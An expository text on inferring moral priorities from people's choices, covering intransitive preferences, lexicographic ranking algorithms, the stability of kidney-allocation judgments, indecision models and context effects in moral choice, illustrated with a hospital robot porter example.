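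Unlike the cycles described earlier, this one comes from a single porter whose priority structure never changes. If the hospital repeats the three questions, the porter will give the same three answers, so the test for wavering detects none. Yet no norm weights fit the answers, since the total for b would have to be lower than for a, the total for c lower than for b, and the total for a lower than for c. A Bradley-Terry model with a score for each route also fails. Its best fit gives all three routes the same score, so it predicts that the porter chooses at random between any two routes, even though the porter's answers never vary.

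LORI can represent this porter. With the parameters used above, b beats a 86% of the time, c beats b 86% of the time and a beats c 88% of the time. Hüyük and colleagues show that a single reward function with a threshold cannot produce such a cycle. If x beats y more than half the time, x's reward must exceed y's by more than ε. If y also beats z more than half the time, x's reward exceeds z's by more than 2ε, so x beats z more than half the time too.

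The idea goes back to the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) gives the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. When two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, the employer ignores the difference and hires the more experienced one. This rule is sensible for any pair of candidates, but with three it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

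To test whether people do this, Tversky made up five gambles. From the first to the last, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24, and the prize fell from $5 to $4 in steps of 25 cents. He gave 18 students a short preliminary test and kept the eight who seemed likely to ignore small differences in the chance of winning. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student preferred each gamble to the next one 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, all in the predicted direction.

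In a second experiment, 15 selected students chose between college applicants, and their choices formed cycles in 31% of the triples of applicants. The best-fitting preferences without cycles predicted cycles in 20%. None of the students had noticed the cycles. One said of the threshold rule, "It is a reasonable way to make choices."

Other researchers have disputed how common such cycles are. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) explain in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky's statistical analysis did not allow each participant a different true order of preference. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) recount in *Violations of transitive preference* that a corrected version of his test found clear cycles in only one of the eight students. When they reanalysed his data and four replications with newer methods, a model that allows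 cycles fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people had the cycles that one well-known threshold model predicts, and that most people combine attributes instead of taking them one at a time. Tversky and several of the replications also used gambles built to produce cycles, so the rate among porters could be much lower.

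A cycle doesn't prove that someone uses a threshold, either. For about a fifth of all participants, Ranyard and colleagues found better support for a model in which people weigh a difference in chance against a difference in prize. Tversky had proved that such a model can produce cycles too. Suppose a porter turns the difference on each norm into an advantage or a disadvantage and adds these up. With three or more norms, cycles are impossible only if every advantage is proportional to the difference, which amounts to using norm weights. If the porter compares two routes and counts a second extra intrusion as slightly worse than the first, some set of routes will produce a cycle.

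### Elimination by aspects

The cycle doesn't determine which route the porter should take when all three are available. One possible rule is to discard every route with more than one intrusion above the minimum and take the least late of the rest. This removes c and selects b over a. But if a is closed, the same rule selects c over b. The choice between b and c therefore depends on whether a is available, as in the context effects described earlier.

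In 1972 Tversky proposed that people choose by eliminating options one aspect at a time. *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, and so on until one is left. In Tversky's theory, the person picks an aspect at each stage with a probability proportional to its importance and eliminates the options that lack it, so the order of the aspects is partly random.

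For two options there is a simple formula, which the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* attribute to earlier work by the psychologist Frank Restle:

P(x over y) = v(aspects only x has) / (v(aspects only x has) + v(aspects only y has))

Here v is the total importance of the aspects. Suppose being on time has importance 7 and being quiet has importance 3. The short route is on time but loud, and the long route is quiet but late. Both keep clear of patients, so that aspect doesn't affect the choice, and the porter takes the short route with probability 7/(7 + 3) = 0.7.

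A porter whose strict ranking of the norms shifts from trip to trip could also produce the 14 to six split. In LORI, the ranking stays fixed and the comparisons are noisy. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that elimination by aspects follows from giving each aspect a random utility, and that the logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to choices among more than two options, is a special case. A log of one-against-one conflicts therefore cannot distinguish a porter who weighs the norms noisily from one who ranks them differently from trip to trip.

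### The ranking that agrees with the most choices

A simpler approach uses no noise parameters and looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. In the earlier counts, which no set of weights could match, 14 of 20 choices favored T over Q, 15 of 20 favored D over T, and 12 of 20 favored D over Q. The ranking D, T, Q agrees with 41 of the 60 choices, and the next best, D, Q, T, agrees with 33. The mismatch with the weights makes no difference, because only the direction of each majority matters here. The drawback is that a majority of 12 has the same effect as a majority of 20.

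Three norms can be ranked in only six ways, but ten can be ranked in more than 3.6 million. *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) proves that the general problem of finding the ranking with the fewest contradictions is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Unless such a method exists, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a ranking with, for instance, at most 100 times the minimum number of contradictions.

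The problem is hard largely because the choices are inconsistent. Schmitt and Martignon show that it remains NP-complete even when each option breaks at most one norm, as in the one-against-one conflicts. But if the choices in those conflicts never contradict one another or form a cycle, a computer can find the ranking in time proportional to the size of the log.

They also analyse a greedy algorithm that puts first the norm agreeing with the largest share of the choices it decides, sets those choices aside, and repeats the calculation on the rest. If a ranking that contradicts none of the choices exists, the greedy algorithm always finds one. A popular shortcut that scores every norm only once, at the start, lacks this guarantee. When no perfect ranking exists, the greedy result can be worse than the best ranking by a factor that grows with the number of norms.

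An exact search is still practical for a moderate number of norms. Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, use the fact that the fourth norm in a ranking decides only the choices on which the first three tie. Those choices stay the same if the first three norms are reordered. The algorithm can therefore store the best order for each set of norms and build up from small sets to large ones. There are 1,024 sets for ten norms and more than a billion for 30.

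Moussa and Liu tested this on choices generated from a hidden random ranking of ten attributes with five values each, with 15% of the choices reversed. The exact method predicted new choices best. A genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random rankings and repeatedly varies the best 50, came within one percentage point of it, and the greedy algorithm came last. In *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019) turned the search into a continuous problem and predicted individuals' choices of electronic tablets better than a greedy algorithm or a logit model did.

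The calculation becomes much easier if the log records only what people chose, not what they rejected, but the result is less trustworthy. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) prove in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* that a simple sort of the attributes finds the ranking that places the chosen items as high as possible on average. For norms that are either kept or broken, and mostly kept, the sort puts the norm that people keep most often at the top. A hospital that used it would put D first if few routes went near patients, even if porters broke D whenever it conflicted with another norm.

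### A ranking for each group

Moussa and Liu reversed choices at random, but six porters who always put Q first are not making random errors. Fitting a single best ranking would mean counting all their answers as contradictions and ignoring them. Jedidi and Kohli (2008), in *Inferring latent class lexicographic rules from choice data*, instead look for groups of people, without knowing in advance who belongs to which, and estimate one lexicographic rule for each group. They applied the method to a television manufacturer's data. They pool people because one person seldom gives enough answers to reveal a whole ranking, which is also true at the hospital.

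Two groups of porters, one ranking T above Q and the other Q above T, can account for every answer in the hospital's log. This means little if each porter answered only once, because two opposite rankings fit any set of answers to one question. If each porter instead decides all three conflicts among T, Q and D, there are eight possible sets of answers, and six of them match a ranking. The other two are cycles, and a porter who answered by tossing a coin would produce one a quarter of the time. If far fewer than a quarter of the porters give cyclic answers, their answers are not just noise.

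A few cycles would not rule out a ranking with thresholds. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2007), an earlier study of preferences for personal computers, found that two thirds of the participants used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used the standard kind. One of the variants distinguishes only between acceptable and unacceptable attribute values. If porters resemble computer buyers, a method that looks only for standard rankings would misdescribe most of them, including many who put one norm first.

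## The same kidney-allocation questions asked again

A ranking for each group of porters assumes that each porter has a settled view. Checking this requires asking the same person about the same conflict several times, on different days. Researchers have done this by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The rules people apply can conflict, such as "save the most years of life" and "help those who have waited longest", so the weight someone gives to a feature of the patients works like a norm weight. Developers have already used weights learned from such choices in a kidney-exchange algorithm. If people's choices change from day to day, those weights depend partly on when the survey took place.

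### Six questions, up to ten answers each

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) invited members of the public to five online sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Each session contained 60 pairs of hypothetical patients described by eight features, including dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The researchers analysed the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions, 132 of whom completed all five.

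Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and features each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The two middle pairs had two features on each side, and the two hardest had four on each side. In one of the hardest, patient A had waited nine years and had no criminal record, while patient B had waited seven years and had two convictions. But B had four dependents to A's two, and would gain 15 years of life to A's 10.

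Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their more frequent answer:

response stability = (times the person gave their more frequent answer) / (times they saw the pair)

If one porter gave all 20 answers in the hospital's log, that porter's response stability would be 14/20, or 0.7. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the trade-offs were harder.

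These percentages make people look steadier than they are. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The measure also can't fall below 0.5, and someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would score 0.66 on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had run a smaller version with up to ten sessions in two weeks. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs that the researchers expected to be easy, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to each repeated pair. Misclicks are unlikely to explain these changes,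 since a pop-up window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

For one of the controversial pairs, 53% of all answers favoured patient A, but individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. If everyone had chosen A with a probability of 0.53 on each occasion, they would have given their usual answer only about 60% of the time on average. Most of the split therefore came from people who disagreed with one another, and a smaller part from people who wavered. Asking each person only once would not have shown this, because the result would have been the same 53% whether people disagreed or wavered.

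### Whether the weights change too

A changed answer doesn't necessarily mean a changed priority structure. To look for changes in the structure itself, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model, which here works like a Bradley-Terry model, to each person's 60 answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions choose between the patients in 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the models' agreement, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

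model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Model stability equals 1 if the models always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.7. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Two models fitted to the same person's answers can disagree even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 answers don't determine the weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect with simulated participants who always followed the same strict ranking, such as waiting time first and dependents second. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on about 88% of all possible pairs. For real people, models of the same person's sessions agreed on about 80%,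 and models of different people agreed on 73% to 75%.

Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 88% and 80% as evidence that people change how they decide. But their simulated participants never made mistakes, and a real person with fixed weights who sometimes did would also score below 88%. The small gap between 80% and 75% probably understates how much more people resemble themselves than others, because the models of different people used all their sessions and so had less estimation error than the models of single sessions.

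### Four groups and three mechanisms

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 participants at the median of response stability and again at the median of model stability, summed over successive sessions. They measured how many features each person relied on using the entropy of the feature importances in the fitted model, which is zero if only one feature matters and about 2.08 if all eight matter equally.

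| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of successive sessions | People | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few at first, and fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at first, but fewer later |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most of all, with changing importances |

The researchers propose three mechanisms. People in the first two groups came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. The third group kept roughly the same complicated model but still changed their answers. The fourth group substantially changed the importance they gave to the features between sessions.

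The evidence for the third mechanism is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the fourth group's cumulative change in feature importances. A cumulative total of squared changes can never fall, so some positive correlation was guaranteed. The high total in this group is better evidence, but random answers would also produce it, since a model fitted to 60 random answers spreads its weights over all the features, and does so differently each time. The fourth group also spent less time on each question than the third, which is consistent with careless answering, though everyone in the analysis had passed attention checks.

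Keswani and colleagues then tested how well AI models predicted each person's choices. One was a Bradley-Terry model with scores from a neural network. They trained one network per person on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate averaged 0.16 higher for the fourth group than for the first. A version of the language model GPT-2, trained on half of everyone's answers, had a higher error rate than the networks in every group, but the gap between the first and fourth groups was only 0.05.

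Part of the 0.16 is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer one time in five, even a perfect model of their usual answers will be wrong 20% of the time on those questions. Changes over time seem to explain less. Keswani and colleagues trained networks on a single session and tested them on later ones. When they trained on the first session, the predicted error on the first later question was 0.24 for the fourth group and 0.14 for the first. By the 240th later question, the fourth group's error had risen by roughly 0.06 and the first group's by 0.03, so most of the gap between the groups was there from the start.

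### Random noise or a change of mind

Methods that learn priorities usually assume that inconsistent answers are random noise around a fixed priority structure. The simplest version assumes that every answer is equally likely to be wrong, as in the simulations described earlier that reversed some answers at random. The kidney results contradict this version, because people rarely changed their answers to the easy pairs but often changed their answers to the hard ones.

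In the Bradley-Terry model, noise matters most when two scores are close, so even a person with fixed weights will change their answers more often on those pairs. Keswani and colleagues measured difficulty by the difference between the two patients' scores, using weights estimated from the pairs that weren't repeated, and found that smaller differences went with less stable answers. Boerstler and colleagues found the same in their controversial pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this dependence on difficulty, though Keswani and colleagues conclude from it that instability is more than random noise.

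The number of features a person uses is better evidence against the standard assumption that noise is the same size for everyone. Under that assumption, the number of features would have no effect once the difference in scores was known. But response stability was lower for people with higher entropy, even after allowing for difficulty. Going from one feature to eight equally important ones lowered the predicted stability by about 0.24. Perhaps someone who uses many features loses track of some, or weighs them slightly differently each time. The direction of cause is uncertain, however, because random answers also raise the estimated entropy.

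The number of differences between the patients doesn't seem to matter in itself. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, the patients in all three controversial pairs differed in five features, but so did the patients in an easy pair on which people gave their usual answer 99% of the time. Four of the five differences in that easy pair favoured the same patient. Hurrying doesn't explain the changed answers either. On the controversial pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one case.

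If people change their minds after careful thought, the change should last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested this in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* with six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in the story should act, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. On average across the dilemmas, 14% of the 288 people analysed moved from one side of the scale to the other. After another week, 241 of them rated the dilemmas a third time. People who had switched sides on a dilemma once had about five times the odds of switching again.

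Only 16% of the participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. They made about 19% of the switches between the first two sessions. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would switch. Most of the changes therefore look like wavering, and perhaps a fifth or fewer reflect a considered change. People near the middle of the scale would switch sides repeatedly even if their underlying view stayed the same, as the Bradley-Terry model would also predict.

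### What the choices leave out

A record of people's choices can look inconsistent because it leaves out their reasons for changing their minds. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people while they chose between kidney patients. Four changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered while explaining their view. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, but began to use them after noticing that they might indicate quality of life.

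Six of the 20 interviewees were unsure of some of their judgments. Several wanted more information about the patients and said it could change their decision. Someone who has to guess the missing information may guess differently on another day, and so answer differently even though their priorities haven't changed. One interviewee chose a patient with a dependent and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey would have recorded this as an ordinary vote for that patient.

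Some apparent changes arose because people used rules more complicated than a weighted sum. One interviewee gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects. Others used thresholds, which can make choices inconsistent even without noise. Even if someone applies such a rule consistently, fitting a weighted sum to different questions in each session can produce different weights.

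### When people would rather not choose

Most surveys of this kind require people to choose one of the patients. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 60 people 15 kidney questions in this form, and asked another 62 people the same questions with the option of flipping a coin. The first group cast 751 votes for the more popular patient in each pair and 149 for the other. The second group cast 581 votes for the more popular patient and 74 for the other, and chose the coin 275 times.

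Neither leaving out the coin flips nor counting each one as half a vote for each patient reproduces the forced choices. The less popular patient received 16.6% of the forced votes, but in the second group that patient's share is 11.3% with the flips left out and 22.7% with them counted as half votes. Assuming the groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin must have split about 71 to 29 in favour of the more popular patient when they had to choose.

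That nearly matches the split in the hospital's log. Twenty porters who would all rather toss a coin could produce 14 choices for T and six for Q because the hospital made them choose. McElfresh and colleagues give a similar example with two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Most people who had to choose gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most who could flip a coin did. The forced answers suggest a clear priority where many people would prefer not to apply one.

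People can be undecided for several reasons, and McElfresh and colleagues turned these into models. All of them are random utility models in which flipping a coin is a third option with its own score. In the difference model, the score for choosing patient x is u(x) − u(y), where u is the value the person gives each patient, the score for choosing y is u(y) − u(x), and the score for flipping a coin is a constant λ. With d = u(x) − u(y),

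P(coin) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^d + e^−d)

If λ is 0.5, the person flips a coin 45% of the time when the patients are equally good and 18% of the time when the difference between them, d, is 2. In a second model, people are undecided when both patients seem deserving. In a third, they are undecided when neither does, and in a fourth, they are undecided unless one patient is better on every feature.

The researchers fitted these models to 40 answers each from 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The difference model fitted 29 people best, the model in which both patients are deserving fitted 22, and an ordinary model without a special account of indecision fitted five. A neural network fitted 30 people best, but it doesn't explain why they were undecided. Each person's classification is uncertain because it rests on 20 answers for training and 20 for testing. Still, a coin flip evidently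 doesn't always mean that the two options are nearly equal.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used such questions in *Who Gets the Kidney?* to compare people's choices with those of language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models chose the coin flip far less often than people did, and rewording that option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. The researchers then trained four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's remaining ten. When the coin flip was an option, training raised the best model's accuracy from 45% to 66%, and all four models began to express indecision.

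More than 60% of the trained models' coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. The training examples described the patients but not the person answering, so a model could learn roughly how often people flip a coin for a given kind of pair of patients, but not which people are undecided.

### Fitting one person's answers

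Suppose one porter resolved the same conflict between T and Q four times in each of five sessions, favoring T 14 times and Q six times. The hospital could average all the answers, rely on the latest ones, discard some or ask again. The choice depends largely on the order in which the answers came.

If the six answers for Q are scattered among the 14 for T, averaging is reasonable. It gives the familiar weight difference of 0.85 and uses all the data to estimate a tendency that doesn't change. In random order, the porter's answers would switch between T and Q about 8.4 times on average. If the porter instead answered Q six times and then T 14 times, there would be one switch. Only one in 38,760 random orderings puts all six Q answers first, so this pattern would be strong evidence that the porter's view had changed, and the average would describe a view the porter never held.

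In that case, the latest answers are a better guide. If each session counts half as much as the one after it, the weighted share of T rises to 94% and the weight difference to 2.67. This weighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the porter's tendency never changed, the weighted answers would give about as much information as 11 equally weighted ones, and the standard error would rise from 0.49 to 0.65.

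A trend can also come from fatigue, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues point out that the people who came to rely on fewer features may have become tired or worked out what mattered to them. Choices alone can't show which. At the end of the fifth session, these people tended to report relying on more features than their choices showed. They might have been saving effort, although the difference between the groups was only borderline statistically significant. Fatigue should also grow during a session and fade before the next, whereas a considered change should carry over.

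The hospital can justifiably discard answers when it has evidence of inattention that doesn't depend on the answer, such as a failed attention check. Discarding the six answers for Q because they are unusual would make a 70% tendency look like an absolute priority. Removing very slow answers is also risky, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Dropping the difficult questions would remove the ones that reveal most about how the porter trades one norm against another, as Boerstler and colleagues observe.

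Asking again is worthwhile when the stakes are high and the answers are close to evenly split or follow a trend. But the hospital can waste questions if it picks each new one based on old answers. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose answers varied for different reasons. When the weights were fixed and only close calls were noisy, one method of selecting informative questions led to faster learning than asking random ones. When the weights varied from answer to answer, selection helped only if the variation was small. When the simulated person adopted entirely new priorities and there were many features, selected questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, because the method still relied on answers from before the change.

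When the porter's two answers conflict, the hospital could also show them to the porter, ask for a reason and allow "I can't decide" as a reply, since the first question collected neither reasons nor indecision. If the porter gives a reason for the later answer, the hospital can fit the weights to the later answers. If the porter can't decide, the hospital should record that separately, not as half a vote for each norm. It would still have to decide what the robot does in such cases. Boerstler and colleagues note that the people affected are not indifferent, even when the person choosing is.

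## Moral choices that depend on the options offered

The people in the kidney studies saw the same pairs of patients each time, so a change in options can't explain why their answers changed. In a hospital, the options change often. If a corridor closes or a lift breaks down, a porter who had three routes yesterday may have two today. Priorities learned from one set of routes are useful to a robot only if they also hold for other sets.

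### A copy of the quiet route

The logit model assumes that they do. Its assumption is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, state exactly. If options x and y appear on both list A and list B, then

P(x from A) / P(y from A) = P(x from B) / P(y from B)

Suppose porters split evenly between a fast route and a quiet one, and the hospital then opens a second, equally attractive quiet corridor alongside the first. The model keeps the odds between the fast route and the first quiet one at 1 to 1, so it predicts a third of the trips on each route. But porters in a hurry have no reason to switch to the new corridor, which is also slower. If porters treat the two quiet corridors as one option, half will take the fast route and a quarter will take each quiet one.

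The assumption also distorts the norm weights. In a 50/25/25 split, porters choose the fast route twice as often as each quiet one, so the logit model makes the weight of punctuality ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than that of quiet. Before the new corridor opened, the same porters' choices implied equal weights.

This is the similarity effect, in which similar options split choices between them as similar candidates split a vote. It can appear even if nobody's priorities depend on the list. If half the porters always go fast, and the other half always go quiet and pick either quiet corridor at random, the total is again 50/25/25. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, point out that mixture models explain context effects this way, with fixed preferences in each group and an effect that exists only in the pooled data. To find out whether individual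 porters' priorities depend on the list, the hospital needs each porter's choices from several lists.

### Compromises in a war dilemma

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested individuals on many lists of options. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. Conventional fighting would kill soldiers on both sides, all of them drafted. Bombing would end the war sooner but kill civilians, who had opposed the war. In one version, 6 million soldiers die if the country bombs nobody, and almost none die if it sacrifices 4 million civilians. Trolley problems allow only the two extremes, but here people could also choose something in between.

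Each participant judged 21 scenarios, which differed in the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian sacrificed. Fifteen offered intermediate options. Participants also judged a second version of the same scenarios, in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Of the participants, 71% chose a compromise in at least one version.

Strict rankings and weighted sums of norms both lead to extreme choices, so neither explains these compromises. A strict ranking spares every civilian if civilians come first and saves every soldier if soldiers come first. In a weighted sum, if a civilian has weight 1, a soldier has weight 0.6, and sacrificing one civilian saves two soldiers, each sacrifice adds 0.2 to the total. The highest total therefore comes from sacrificing as many civilians as the scenario allows.

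To test whether a person's judgments fit together, Guzmán and colleagues used the generalised axiom of revealed preference from economics. By choosing an option, a person reveals that it is at least as good as everything else on the list. The axiom forbids a series of such comparisons from contradicting itself. For example:

- In one scenario, sacrificing 2 million civilians would save 7 million soldiers. A participant sacrifices nobody, which reveals that sparing 2 million civilians is at least as good as saving 7 million soldiers, and so better than saving 6 million.
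- In another, sacrificing 3 million civilians would save 6 million soldiers, and sacrificing 1 million would save 2 million. The participant sacrifices all 3 million, which reveals that saving 6 million soldiers is at least as good as sparing 2 million civilians and saving 2 million soldiers, and so better than sparing 2 million civilians alone.

These answers contradict each other. In the original version, 71% of participants had no contradictions. The share was 77% when the civilians had supported the war and 78% when the soldiers had volunteered. Of those who chose compromises, 58% to 64% had none, depending on the version. Simulated people who answered at random typically had 61 contradictions. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people by taking the answer to each scenario from a randomly chosen participant. These simulated people responded to the numbers as real people did on average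 but had no view of their own. They typically had 45 contradictions, and almost none had zero.

Passing the test is easier than these comparisons suggest. About a fifth of the participants chose the same extreme every time, which can never produce a contradiction. An inflexible rule can also produce compromises that pass, although Guzmán and colleagues say that none does. Someone who always sacrificed half the civilians would pass, apart from the effects of rounding, because this rule maximises the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. The average participant didn't follow this rule, however, and saved a larger share of the soldiers when each sacrifice saved more of them.

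The researchers fitted a function to the average answers, and its estimated form is close to

rightness = √(α × civilians spared) + √((1 − α) × soldiers saved)

where α is the weight of civilians. The square roots make each further life on one side add less than the one before, which favours compromises. If each sacrifice saves r soldiers, the best choice spares a share α / (α + (1 − α)r) of the civilians. The estimate of α was 0.61 in the original version, so with r = 2 the country should spare about 44% of them. When the soldiers had volunteered, α was 0.80 and the share is about two thirds. When the civilians had supported the war, α was 0.49 and the share is about a third.

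Most people therefore kept a consistent set of priorities across 21 lists, and changed those priorities when the facts about consent changed. Psychologists disagree about how they did this. Joshua Greene, who explains moral judgment as a contest between emotional alarms and deliberate reasoning, replied that his theory allows for compromises. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) argues that the theory cannot produce compromises that pass the consistency test.

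### Two trolleys at once

All the options in the war dilemma traded the same two things. Priorities seem less stable when a new option brings in a different moral consideration. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) used two versions of the trolley problem with 300 people. In the divert case, a runaway boxcar will kill three workers unless someone flips a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the drop case, a runaway boxcar will kill five workers unless someone flips a switch that drops a large man in front of it. In the group that saw only the divert case, 75.5% flipped the switch, compared with 41% in the group that saw only the drop case. A third group saw both cases happening at the same time and could flip one switch or neither.

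The separate answers give odds of about 3.1 to 1 for diverting over doing nothing, and 0.7 to 1 for dropping over doing nothing. If the odds stayed the same, the logit model would predict the choices of the third group:

| Choice when both cases occur together | Predicted by the logit model | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Divert | 65% | 18% |
| Drop | 15% | 45% |
| Do nothing | 21% | 37% |

The extra deaths in the joint case don't explain the difference, because five people die on the other track whether one diverts or does nothing. Compared with doing nothing, diverting still saves three people and kills one, so a weighted sum gives the same differences in score as before.

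A mixture of people with different fixed priorities doesn't explain these choices either. In any random utility model, adding an option can't make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Yet 24.5% of people chose to do nothing when they saw only the divert case, and 37.2% when they saw both cases. That rise was of borderline statistical significance. In a second experiment, the rise was clear when people said what they would do (12.5% to 34.5%), but smaller and not significant when they said what people should do (27% to 36%).

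Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that people who face both cases at once look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" favours dropping the man, and "do no harm" favours doing nothing. Diverting is best only under the principle that harm is allowed as a side effect but not as a means, which few people can state. In the second experiment, the researchers asked people what they would do if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 30 who had chosen to do nothing, 19 chose to drop the man and nine to divert, so the group doesn't seem to have been strongly committed to avoiding the more direct harm.

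### A rescue plan that nobody should choose

The divert case and the joint case differ in both the number of options and the moral considerations involved. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, changed only an option that nobody should choose. They asked 51 students to choose rescue plans after a disaster such as a hurricane. Each student answered ten pairs of questions, drawn at random from a pool of 40. Both questions in a pair offered the same plans A and B but a different third plan. In one pair, plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people and plan B had a 30% chance of saving 33. The third plan in one question was a worse version of A, with a 40% chance of saving 22, and in the other it was a worse version of B, with a 25% chance of saving 33.

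Among students who switched between A and B, about four in five moved towards the plan that beat the decoy. If they had only been wavering, about as many would have moved away from it as towards it. There was no such tendency in a control condition where both plans beat the decoy. This comparison separates context effects from the day-to-day inconsistency in the kidney studies.

The effect was smaller in a later experiment with 456 people and seven different scenarios, such as choosing between a faster delivery of emergency medicine and a less polluting one. People gave the same answer in about 80% of the pairs. They switched toward the option that was similar to the decoy but better in about 10%, and in the opposite direction in about 5%. The difference suggests that the decoy changed the answer in only about 5% of the pairs. However, participants saw both versions in one session and may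 have remembered their first answers. Telling some of them in advance about dominated options made no difference.

Hao and Lewis also found that a decoy for one person may be the best option for another. In one scenario, people chose which robber to release from an overcrowded jail, and the design assumed that robbing someone to buy medicine for a sick child was more forgivable than doing so for a sick parent. Someone who thinks the opposite would prefer the intended decoy to the intended target. A simulation that gave each person their own rankings reproduced part of the variation between scenarios.

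### Models in which options affect one another

Seshadri and colleagues propose a model in which each option on the list raises or lowers the scores of the others. Write u(x, z) for the effect of option z on the score of x. Then

score of x = the sum of u(x, z) over every other option z on the list

and the probability of choosing x is proportional to e^score. For the hospital, let every effect be zero except those between the two quiet corridors, which lower each other's score by 0.69. When a porter chooses between the fast route and one quiet corridor, both score zero and the split is even. When all three are available, the fast route still scores zero and each quiet corridor scores −0.69. Since e^−0.69 is 0.5, the shares are 50/25/25.

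A survey that offers only two options at a time cannot detect this. If the hospital asks porters to choose between the two quiet corridors, both score −0.69 and the answers split evenly, as they would if the effects were zero. All three pairs therefore split 50/50 whether the three-way choice would be 50/25/25 or a third each. Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from lists of a single size never determine the effects, however many people answer. The Moral Machine survey has this limitation because it showed two outcomes at a time.

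The model needs much more data than the logit model. With n options, the logit model has n − 1 free scores and this model has n(n − 1) − 1 free effects. For ten routes, that is 9 scores and 89 effects. Choices from every pair and every set of three are enough to determine these effects. Ten routes give 165 such lists, so at 20 answers per list the hospital would need 3,300 answers. A smaller selection of lists may also be enough, and the researchers offer a simplified version that describes each option with a few numbers.

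Data from two surveys of how people around San Francisco travel to work and to the shops, with 5,029 and 3,157 choices, clearly contradicted the assumption of fixed odds. The new model was better than the logit and mixture models at predicting choices that weren't used to fit it. Neither survey involved moral conflicts.

Tomlinson and Benson instead let the weights depend on the average of the options on the list:

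weights for this list = θ + A × (average features of the options)

Here θ is the usual set of weights, and A is a table showing how the average of each feature changes the weight of every feature. With d features, the model has d + d² numbers to estimate, so three norms need 12 numbers instead of 3. It can also make predictions about a route that no porter has used, because it depends on the route's features and not its identity.

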